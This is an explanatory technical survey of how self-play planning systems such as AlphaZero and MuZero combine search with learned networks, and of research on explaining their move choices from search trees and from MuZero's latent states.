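# Interpretability of learned planning systems that combine search with learned models

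## How does a planning system trained by self-play choose a move?

Learned planning systems choose actions by combining neural networks, which score a situation in a single pass, with a search through what might follow from each available action. The best-known examples play board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its successor MuZero, from 2019, matched that level without being given the rules. Interpretability is the study of how such systems arrive at their outputs, in terms a person can follow and check.

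Game-playing programs, called engines, output moves and numbers without giving reasons. An engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest, as *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) notes, but not the chess ideas behind the ranking.

AlphaZero grew out of work on Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned from records of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and beat the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied the method to chess and shogi with few changes. According to *Minibal* (2026), AlphaZero's design became a dominant template for games in which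 both players see the whole position.

### The network and the search

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and returns two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each available move. The value $v$ is a number estimating the expected outcome for the side to move, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. In chess, the policy covers 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of leaving each), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The policy and value share most of the network's layers.

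AlphaZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), although its network could play without search by taking the move with the highest policy probability. The search builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. The root is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to a further position. Each simulation has four steps.

1. Selection: from the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under the rule given below, until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain.
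2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move. Each branch starts with a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluation: the network computes policy and value for the new position, and the program stores the policy on the new branches.
4. Backup: the program carries the value back along the path to the root. It adds one to the visit count of each move on the path and updates that move's average value, reversing the sign from one player to the other.

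Older programs evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, and this randomness gave Monte Carlo tree search its name. AlphaZero uses the network's value instead of random play, so the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls "Monte Carlo" a misnomer.

During selection, the program picks the move $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

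Here $s$ is the position and $a$ is the candidate move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of all simulations that have passed through $a$, and the visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of those simulations. $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network's policy gave to $a$ before any search. The sum over every move $b$ available in $s$ counts all the visits made from that position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration relative to the results so far.

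A move can score highly because of good results, which raise $Q$, or because it has a high policy probability and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its exploration bonus, while visits to other moves slowly enlarge it, so a neglected move's score rises until the search tries it again. The rule is a variant of PUCT, which Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Programs still use it in 2026, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives it in the same form. In MuZero, $c$ grows with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

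When the simulations run out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a new policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The program raises each move's visit count to the power $1/\tau$ and then scales the results so that they add up to one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the program's choices vary. At $\tau = 1$ it plays each move in proportion to its visits; as $\tau$ approaches zero it always plays the most visited move, which is how AlphaZero plays in matches. Following the most visited move from the root, then the most visited reply, and so on, gives the principal variation, the line that the search ranks best for both sides.

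### Two moves and 100 simulations

Suppose a position offers only two moves. The network gives move A a policy of 0.7 and move B a policy of 0.3. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1, every simulation through B returns 0.4, and $c = 1$. An unvisited move has $Q = 0$, as in AlphaGo Zero, and ties go to the move with the higher policy. The rule then produces the following counts, shown with the scores used to choose the next simulation's move.

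| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.403 | 0.520 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.563 | 0.559 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| 800 | 63 | 737 | 0.409 | 0.411 |

The first three simulations all go to A because the network ranked it higher. By then B's exploration bonus has grown large enough for the search to try B. That trial returns 0.4, and B soon overtakes A. After 100 simulations A has 20 visits and B has 80, so the search has reversed the network's ranking. The two scores are now nearly equal. The rule tends to keep them close because the move with the higher score receives the next visit, which usually lowers its score.

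Move A's share of visits falls from 20% to about 8% between 100 and 800 simulations although nothing about A has changed, so a share of visits is not the probability that a move is best. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) interprets AlphaZero's visit distribution more exactly, as an approximate solution to an optimisation problem that balances high value against closeness to the network's original policy. The solution depends mostly on the original policy when there are few simulations and mostly on the values when there are many.

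In a real game, unlike in the example, the values returned through a move change as the tree beneath it grows, so $Q$ can rise or fall late in the search when the search finds a strong reply. $Q$ is also an average over everything examined beneath a move. Traditional chess engines instead compute a minimax value, which assumes the best play by both sides and depends on the single position at the end of that line. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because its errors then tend to cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading traditional engine of the time, and lost none of their 100 games. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network for evaluation too.

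### How much of the strength comes from search

Researchers measure playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences matter. If players $a$ and $b$ have ratings $e_a$ and $e_b$, the model estimates

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(e_b-e_a)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. The AlphaZero paper prints the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten, which would give 62% for 200 points if read literally. The AlphaGo Zero paper equates 200 points with 75%, which fits base 10. Frequent draws, as in top-level chess, compress rating differences.

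Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played without search by choosing the move with the highest policy probability, at 3,055 Elo. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. The 2,130-point gap is too large to convert reliably into a winning percentage, but search clearly made the program much stronger. The raw network was still strong, rating within 90 points of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Explaining AlphaGo Zero's play therefore requires an account of both the network's considerable skill and the large improvement from search.

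### From search results to training targets

Search has two roles in these systems. In a match it picks the move, and during training it also produces the examples from which the network learns. Training begins with random parameters. The program plays games against itself, running a search at every move, and stores three things for each position: the position $s$, the search policy $\pi$ and the final outcome $z$ of the game. The search policy is available as soon as the search ends, while the outcome has to wait for the end of the game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

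$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term pulls the value towards the actual result. The middle term, a cross-entropy, pulls the network's policy towards the search policy, and the last term keeps the parameters small. In the two-move example, with $\tau = 1$, the network's policy is (0.7, 0.3) and the search policy is (0.2, 0.8). The cross-entropy is 1.03, and it falls to its minimum of 0.50 if the network learns to output (0.2, 0.8). The next search from a similar position would then start by favouring B and could use its simulations on finer questions.

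Over millions of games, this loop trains the network to predict the results of search before any search is run. AlphaZero's chess training took 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move, and ran in nine hours on several thousand specialised processors. The loop works only if search finds something the network did not already favour. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's initial preferences can produce many positions but little new information about the policy. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero therefore mix random noise into the policy at the root during training (a quarter of the total weight in AlphaGo Zero), because search might otherwise never visit a move with a policy near zero.

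This process uses no human games, so the network need not organise its knowledge as human players do. Because training rewards it for reproducing the results of a search, the network might learn to compute over future moves internally, which researchers call look-ahead.

### MuZero: search without the rules

AlphaZero learns its strategy but not the game. Its search relies on a programmed simulator to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise when a game has ended. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the tree with a learned model, a network that predicts what follows an action. MuZero has three functions:

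- The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far (recent board positions, or frames from a video game) into a latent state $s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The prediction function $f$ reads a policy and a value from a latent state, $(\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

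A MuZero simulation follows the four steps already described, with latent states in place of positions. The program applies $h$ once to create the root. It selects a path with the same kind of rule, and when it reaches an untried action, it applies $g$ to obtain a new latent state and $f$ to evaluate it. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where it can consult the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search can continue past the end of a game, where the network should keep predicting the same result.

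During training, the program starts from a real position in a recorded game and applies $g$ once for each of the next actions played, five in the original work. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the search policy, the predicted value with the outcome, and the predicted reward with the real one. The loss does not compare the latent state with the real board. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe the aim as a value-equivalent model, which has to get rewards and values right but may ignore everything else. A latent state therefore need not resemble a position, and Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to find out what it retains.

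MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its play in Go kept improving with up to 100 times the thinking time used in training. On 57 Atari games, the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero already did well there with a single simulation, which amounts to playing straight from the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari policy had absorbed the benefits of search during training, and that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go. How much of a choice can be explained by the search tree therefore depends on the game as well as the algorithm.

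### What there is to explain

Questions about such a system can concern four things. The search tree is a complete record of which moves the program examined in one position, how often, and with what values. For the learned model, which only MuZero and its relatives have, the question is whether its predictions match the real game. The network's activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input, contain whatever it computed in producing its policy and value. The strategy consists of habits that appear over many games, and a good player can describe them without examining the program's internals. For example, chess masters pointed out that AlphaZero often advanced its rook's pawn to h6 against a castled king, where the pawn restricts the king's movement.

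A concept is a property of a position or a line of play that can be identified and used to choose moves, such as the simple property of having both bishops. A linear probe is a linear function, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$, that researchers fit to a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ on many positions to read off such a property. If the probe succeeds on positions outside its training set, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers perform a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and observe whether the output changes as they predicted. Ablation, the crudest kind of intervention, removes the contribution of one part of the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses this method.

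These methods need access to the network, and DeepMind has not released the networks of AlphaZero or MuZero. Most outside research therefore uses two open programs built on the AlphaZero design. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, learned chess from self-play. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) notes that it did so without relying on human chess knowledge. Its recent networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Lin, Jin and colleagues combined causal interventions with a decomposition of one such network into simpler parts in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, fills a similar role in research on Go.

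Explaining a choice, predicting it and verifying that it is good are separate tasks. In the earlier example, anyone with a copy of the program can predict move B by running it, but this doesn't show why the program chose B. A faithful explanation states what determined the choice. In this case, simulations through B returned 0.4, compared with 0.1 for A, and this difference outweighed the network's initial preference for A. A full explanation would also say what in the resulting positions led the network to value them at 0.4. A commentator might say that B protects the king, which could be true and useful to a student even if it played no part in the program's choice.

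Predicting or explaining the choice of B does not establish that B is a good move. The figure of 0.4 is an average of the network's own estimates, so agreement between the search and the network is not independent evidence, and a longer search with the same network can repeat the same mistake. Verification needs evidence from outside the program, ideally from an oracle, a source of exactly correct answers. In chess, endgame tablebases give the optimal move in positions with up to about seven pieces, compared with 32 in the starting position. Programmers compute these tablebases by working backwards from finished games.

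## Can the search tree explain the choice?

A program that searches before it moves leaves a record of what it examined, so it is natural to look there for an explanation of its choice. Baier and Kaisers argued in *Explainable Search* (2020) for a new research direction on explaining the choices of search algorithms.

### What a tree can answer

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, built such explanations for Connect Four and Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. A user can ask why the program recommends a move, why it does not recommend another, and what it would do if the game took a particular course. To answer from the tree, the program first discards most branches, keeping the principal variation and a few alternatives to each of its moves. It then summarises the futures beneath the remaining branches, for instance by giving the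 share of simulations in which a certain piece survives. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (2024) addresses how to reduce the tree for AlphaZero-type planners.

In the two-move example, the answer to "why B?" is that B has the higher average value, 0.4 against 0.1 for A. To answer the contrastive question "why not A?", the program can show the principal variation beside the line that starts with A and continues with the most visited replies. If the opponent has a strong reply to A, it appears in that line as a refutation, a reply with many visits and a low value for the player who chose A. These answers are faithful only to one run of the search, whose visit counts and values determined the choice. Baier and Kaisers point out that another run on the same problem might build a different tree and lead to a different decision.

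### Where the explanation stops

A user can follow the branch for B and see which positions raised or lowered its average estimate of 0.4. But each line ends in another output of the same network, so the tree does not explain why the network produced those estimates.

Older Monte Carlo programs are easier to interpret on this point because they play each simulation to the end of the game. In these programs, a value of 0.4 means that B led to a win in 70% of the simulated games, assuming no draws. Complete games also let researchers count events such as the survival of a piece. AlphaZero's simulations usually stop long before the end of the game, so there is much less to count.

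The network's policy is as opaque as its value, and it determines which alternatives the tree covers. Suppose the example position also has a move C, to which the network gives a policy probability of 0.001. After 100 simulations, C's score under the selection rule is 0.01, compared with about 0.43 for A and B. If the values don't change, the search will first try C after about 160,000 simulations. Until then, the tree contains no evidence about C, even if C wins by force, and the only explanation for not choosing C is that the network gave it a low probability.

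When AlphaZero's search finds a forced checkmate, the tree can prove that the move wins without any estimate from the network, because the rules determine the result of lines that reach the end of the game. MuZero's tree cannot prove this, because it is built with a learned model instead of the rules.

### Extra statistics from search enhancements

One response is to record more information during the search. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) start from techniques that programmers originally added to make the search stronger. None of these techniques needs knowledge of a particular game, and each stores statistics that an explanation can use.

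| Enhancement | What the program stores | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Move-Average Sampling Technique (MAST) | The average result of each move across all simulations, whatever the position | Whether the move is good in general or mainly in this position |
| N-Gram Selection Technique (NST) | The average result of short sequences of moves | Whether the move is a good reply to the opponent's last move |
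| Rapid Action Value Estimation (RAVE) and its generalised form, GRAVE | The average result of simulations in which the move occurs at any later point | Whether this broader average changed the choice |
| Score-bounded MCTS | The best and worst results still possible beneath each move | Which moves are proven wins or losses, and which are forced |
| Proof-number search | The estimated work needed to prove or disprove a win | Whether one side is much closer to a proof than the other |

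Kowalski and colleagues built a prototype in Ludii, which can run more than 1,400 games, and used fixed text templates to turn search statistics into sentences. In one Breakthrough position, the program chose a move with a MAST score of 0.28 over an alternative that scored 0.50. As a reply to the opponent's previous move, however, the chosen move scored 0.72 and the alternative 0.48. The ordinary tree would have shown that the move was best, but not that its strength depended on what the opponent had just played. In another position, score bounds proved a win within two turns.

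An example from Gomoku, the game of five in a row, is less reassuring. The program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. The generated text attributes the choice to the GRAVE statistics but omits how many visits the alternatives had received. The program ran 4,671 simulations across 221 legal moves, 1,111 of them on the chosen move, so an unproven estimate of 100% is probably based on very few simulations. The text still classes 89 moves as highly likely wins in a position that it also describes as balanced. An explanation built from accurate statistics can mislead if the template leaves out how many simulations support them.

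The prototype uses no neural network, and Kowalski and colleagues did not test it with users. Only part of the approach transfers to AlphaZero. MAST and NST draw many of their statistics from moves in simulated games, and AlphaZero does not play out simulated games. Score bounds would transfer more easily, since AlphaZero's simulator recognises finished games. They would help most in endings and sharp tactical positions, where the search can reach a final result.

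### Answering questions in logic

Another approach translates the user's question into a formal statement and checks it against the tree. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, did this for paratransit, a service in which passengers request trips in shared vehicles. Their planner used MCTS to assign each request to a vehicle. Computation tree logic is a language for statements about branching futures, such as

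$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated drop-off time, $t_d$ the time the passenger requested and $t_a$ the permitted delay. The operator $AG$ requires the condition to hold in every state on every path. The explainer checks the nodes of the tree, collects the violations and uses them to fill in an answer template. In one example, it reports that the passenger arrives between 19 and 27 minutes late in about 10% of cases.

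To answer "why not this vehicle?", the explainer first checks whether the alternative would break a constraint, for example because the vehicle is full, and then compares efficiency. If the search barely examined the alternative, the explainer can run more simulations from that point. In one case it added 74 futures and found that the alternative vehicle would deliver the passenger too early in 84% of them. Even the strict operator $AG$ covers only the futures in the tree, and the percentages depend on where the search ran its simulations, so neither guarantees how the real service will behave.

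This precision requires an expert to define the variables, write the formulas and prepare templates for questions and answers for every new problem. A transport planner has ready-made quantities such as delay and capacity. In chess, an expert would have to write a formula for every idea the explanation might need, and ideas that nobody has named would have no formula. MuZero is even harder to explain this way because its latent states contain no labelled variables to check.

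An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate the explanations. Participants preferred them to a map and to a display of the search tree on all four criteria, including understanding and completeness. Showing the whole tree is evidently not enough to explain the choice. Participants' understanding of the tree display did not noticeably improve over five scenarios, although about 60% of them knew at least the basics of MCTS.

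Ratings are weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) asked 22 people to rate explanations of moves in SameGame, a puzzle about removing groups of coloured blocks. Most were AI experts new to the game. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations from tree statistics alone averaged 2.47 and those from board features averaged 3.79. Each type of explanation came with a different board position, which may account for some of the gap. The survey also included a deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. It still scored 3.45 for usefulness and 3.55 for understandability. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length and detail distracted people from checking it.

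### Answering questions with a language model

Language models can let users phrase their questions more freely. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to translate users' free-form questions into logic. The system still relies on 26 predefined question types about the planner's decisions, and on hand-built variables and scoring functions. On 620 test questions, a version built on GPT-4 scored 72% on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 42% for GPT-4o without the framework.

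Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, removed the formal logic. Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model Llama 3.3 turns the question into a structured intent, which names the type of question and the state, action or path that it concerns.
2. A detector checks whether the saved tree contains enough evidence to answer.
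3. If it does not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node.
4. The language model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and estimated risks.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into a hole. They wrote 21 questions, each with its own recorded tree. The model identified the right type of question in 18 cases and the right state in 20, but the right action in only 15. The detector classified all 21 questions correctly, but it follows hand-written rules with a person in the loop, so its score does not show that a language model can judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate the expansion step separately.

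Lu and colleagues checked whether each of the 21 answers contained the agent's choice, the estimated risk, and the state and action in the question. Fifteen contained all three. This check does not establish that the reasoning is right, and the sample answer they print is inconsistent even though the language model had access to the planner's statistics. It gives the action "Down" a risk of 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. It also presents high risk as a separate reason for rejecting the alternatives, although MCTS compares visits and values, and risk affects the choice only through them.

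In *M2-PALE*, Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026) look for patterns across many games instead of interpreting one tree. They recorded 100 games for each side in a version of checkers with three pieces per player. They used process-mining software, which reconstructs recurring sequences of steps from event logs, to turn the records into diagrams, then asked GPT-5 to explain the agent's choices from those diagrams. The logs contain the moves played, the captures and the rewards. They can reveal habits that no single tree shows, but they omit the branches the search rejected, which are needed to explain why the agent didn't choose a different move.

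### How much of the choice comes from search

Even a perfect account of the tree explains only what the search contributed. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured that contribution in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by removing search from different parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks: three Pac-Man and Atari games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

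| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; training targets looked one step ahead | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training but then played directly from its policy, without search, kept about nine tenths of the full score. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from search in the final test. In the other tasks, the policy accounts for most of the agent's performance, so an explanation based on the final tree would miss most of the cause. Search shaped that policy through a very large number of earlier trees, built for other situations.

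Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the tree during training and then tested the policy without search. The limit made little difference in most tasks. Trees only two steps deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees still helped there. In every task except Go, applying the exploration rule only to the first move and sampling later moves from the policy worked as well as applying the rule throughout the tree. A long principal variation may therefore look like the reason for a choice that depended mostly on the first step or two and the network's values there.

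These experiments date from 2020 and cover only one small board game. On the full Go board, search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points, so the tree should explain far more of the choice there than in an Atari game. How much the tree explains can also vary between positions played by the same program. In the two-move example, search reversed the network's preference, so an explanation has to include what the search found. When search confirms the policy's first choice, the network could have made the same choice without a tree.

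In another experiment relevant to "why not?" questions, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action instead of concentrating on those that the policy favours. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each available action once and taking the one with the highest value did much worse than following the policy. They infer that the network's values are less accurate for actions with a low policy probability, which the agent rarely takes in training. Expanding the tree to explain a rejected move can supply the missing visits, but in a system like MuZero the new values come from the network where it is least reliable.

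## What does a learned environment model represent?

A principal variation in MuZero's search tree is, below the root, a sequence of latent states that the learned model predicts. A person's ability to read that sequence as moves on a board depends on what the latent states represent.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's model follows the principle of value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues formulated in 2020. As He and colleagues set out the definition, it concerns a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that assign a value to each situation. For a policy $\pi$, a function $v$ and a number of steps $k$, the model has to reproduce

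$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^k v(s_k)\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $s_k$ is the situation after $k$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The formula adds the rewards from following $\pi$ for $k$ steps to the value of the situation reached. A model is value-equivalent if it gives the same result as the real environment for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$. As $k$ grows without limit, the last term vanishes, and a value-equivalent model must give the true value of every policy in $\Pi$.

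What a value-equivalent model must represent depends on which policies the set contains. In a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end, a model that leaves out the colour of the walls is value-equivalent for every policy. A model that mispredicts steps to the left is still value-equivalent for the single policy "always walk right", but an agent cannot use it to find out whether walking left would be better. To guarantee optimal planning, a model has to be value-equivalent for all deterministic policies.

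MuZero pursues this goal by unrolling its model, that is, by applying $g$ once for each of the next $K$ actions in a recorded game. From a position at time $t$, the loss is

$$L_\mu=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[l^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)\right]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The functions $l^p$, $l^v$ and $l^r$ measure how far the predicted policy $p^k$, value $v^k$ and reward $r^k$ are from the search policy $\pi_{t+k}$, the outcome $z_{t+k}$ and the real reward $u_{t+k}$. In Atari games, $z_{t+k}$ is the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after that. The last term is the same penalty on large parameters as in AlphaZero's loss.

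*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model trained with this loss as misspecified in a way that suits the task, since it can predict values correctly while predicting observations incorrectly. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, when the model is stochastic, losses of this type favour low-variance predictions even if the resulting values are wrong. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its model is deterministic.

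### Two additions that make latent states readable

Researchers who want to see what a latent state contains usually add one or both of two terms to the loss. Observation reconstruction trains a decoder $d$, a further network that turns a latent state back into a board or a video frame. State consistency pulls each unrolled latent state towards the one that the representation function $h$ computes from the real observation at the same moment. The terms are

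$$L_d=\sum_{k=0}^{K}l^d\big(o_{t+k},d(s^k)\big),\qquad L_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}l^c\big(h(o_{t+k}),s^k\big)$$

and the full loss becomes $L_\mu+\lambda_dL_d+\lambda_cL_c$, where the two coefficients set how much each addition counts.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) showed why the second term might be needed. They trained small MuZero agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The real state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, and the latent state had only four, so they could project it into three dimensions with little loss using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. MuZero had recovered much of the task's structure from rewards alone. The grid of positions and velocities reappeared in the latent space, bent and stretched so that states lay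 close together if the car could move quickly between them and far apart if it needed a long detour, even when they looked similar.

They then plotted one successful run in two ways. For the first path they applied $h$ to every real observation, and for the second they applied $h$ once and unrolled the rest with $g$. The two paths should coincide if the model is tracking the real car, but they separated, and the unrolled path was often in a different region. The same situation can have two unrelated latent states, depending on whether MuZero observed it or predicted it. A probe or decoder fitted only to observed states could fail on the predicted states that make up the search tree.

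Predictions can still be good when the paths are separate, because the value and policy functions can learn to use latent states from both regions. To test this, de Vries and colleagues hid the real state from the agent for several steps at a time, so it had to act on its own unrolled latent states. All the agents still solved MountainCar when they saw the real state only every tenth step. One agent trained with state consistency managed with gaps of up to 200 steps, though only in a single run. State consistency and reconstruction also sped up learning in MountainCar, but neither helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives rewards from the start.

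### Boards and video frames decoded from MuZero

In a study revised in 2025, Guei and colleagues moved from toy problems to 9×9 Go, 15×15 Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained a MuZero model with a decoder for each game, unrolling five steps in training, and used state consistency only for the Atari games. The models were small, and training used only 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari.

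Training a decoder jointly with MuZero also changes the latent states it is meant to reveal, because the reconstruction term rewards the model for keeping the whole board in them. Ordinary MuZero training does not directly reward this. Guei and colleagues checked that the decoder did not harm play. In Go, the model with a decoder rated 89 Elo points above the one without, and in Breakout it scored 359, compared with 383 without the decoder. But two models can play equally well with different latent states, so the decoded boards show what a MuZero model can retain, and an unmodified one may retain less.

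In the paper's Breakout experiments with different versions of the loss, decoded frames were mostly wrong when $\lambda_d$ was 15 or lower and much better at 25. Yet the highest score, 384, came from a model with $\lambda_d=1$. Its decoder may have had too little training to extract information that was present in the states, but good play clearly did not require readable states.

With the chosen settings, the decoder reproduced the stones accurately for positions typical of late training. It did worse on positions from the first games of training, which the final model no longer encountered. Stones appeared blurred or in the wrong place, and bricks and ghosts were missing from the Atari images. Unrolling added errors. Go and Gomoku boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20, and in the Atari games the errors were largest for small moving objects. In PCA projections of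 whole board games, observations decoded after unrolling from the first move still followed the real game, but in the Atari games only those unrolled for five steps, the length used in training, stayed close to it.

Guei and colleagues also used the decoder to inspect a search tree for a Gomoku position near the end of the game. Some nodes decoded into clear boards that matched the real ones. Others followed illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and decoded into blurred boards. Still others lay beyond the end of the game, including one in which White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The share of such nodes grew near the end of the game and with the size of the tree.

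These impossible continuations did little damage to the choice of move. The value after White's late row of five still favoured Black, as did the values at deeper nodes. When Guei and colleagues unrolled 500 finished games for another 100 steps, the values matched the actual result for about the first ten steps. But someone who reads the tree as an explanation may find impossible moves in a line even where its value is right.

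### Can planning correct the model's errors?

MuZero plays well although its predictions get worse with depth, and Guei and colleagues argue that planning corrects the errors. Search compares moves by their average values, so the researchers measured how far averages drift. They averaged the values of $N$ successive positions in a game twice, once with latent states computed from the real observations and once with latent states unrolled by the model. The difference between the two averages approximates the error that accumulates in a search tree of depth $N$. They tested depths of 1, 15 and 30. In the board games, a depth of 15 corresponds to about 400 simulations and a depth of 30 to more than 10,000.

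| Game | Observations decoded after unrolling | Effect of averaging on the value error | Play with thousands of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | Clear for a few steps, blurred by 20 | Error falls markedly | Improves |
| Gomoku | As in Go, with more misplaced stones | Error falls, then levels off near 0.2 | Improves |
| Pong | Ball and score blur | Hardly any change | Stays near the maximum score |
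| Breakout | Ball missing even before unrolling | Not measured | Gets worse |
| Ms. Pacman | Pacman and ghosts blur | Not measured | Gets worse |

The theoretical argument rests on two assumptions taken from these measurements. The first is that the error of a single value tends to grow with the number of unrolling steps. The second is that the mean error along a sequence of unrolled states tends to shrink as the sequence gets longer. If $\mu_i$ is the true expected value of move $i$ and $\delta_{i,t}$ is the error in the $t$-th of $n_i$ simulations, the average that the search sees is

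$$\overline{X}_i=\mu_i+\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

If $\Delta_i$ approaches zero for every move, the search eventually settles on the best one, just as it would with perfect values.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which holds only for some kinds of error. Suppose that each error consists of a constant bias $b_i$ and zero-mean noise. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias, so the search compares $\mu_i+b_i$. In the earlier two-move example, A was worth 0.1 and B 0.4. If the learned model overrates the positions after A by 0.4, A's average settles at 0.5 and the search prefers A, even after a million simulations. If the model overrates both moves by 0.4, B still wins. More planning therefore corrects noise but not bias, which is harmless only when it is similar across moves or small compared with the gap between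 their values.

In Go, the unrolled values fluctuate above and below the right level, so averaging reduces the error. In Pong, the model consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates, so a longer average does not help. Guei and colleagues point out that Pong's errors stay within a narrow range, but Pong is a weak test because the agent reaches almost the best possible score with any number of simulations. Breakout and Ms. Pacman would be more informative, because play in those games declined after thousands of simulations. Systematic errors would produce such a decline, but this explanation remains a conjecture without measurements of the averaged error in those games.

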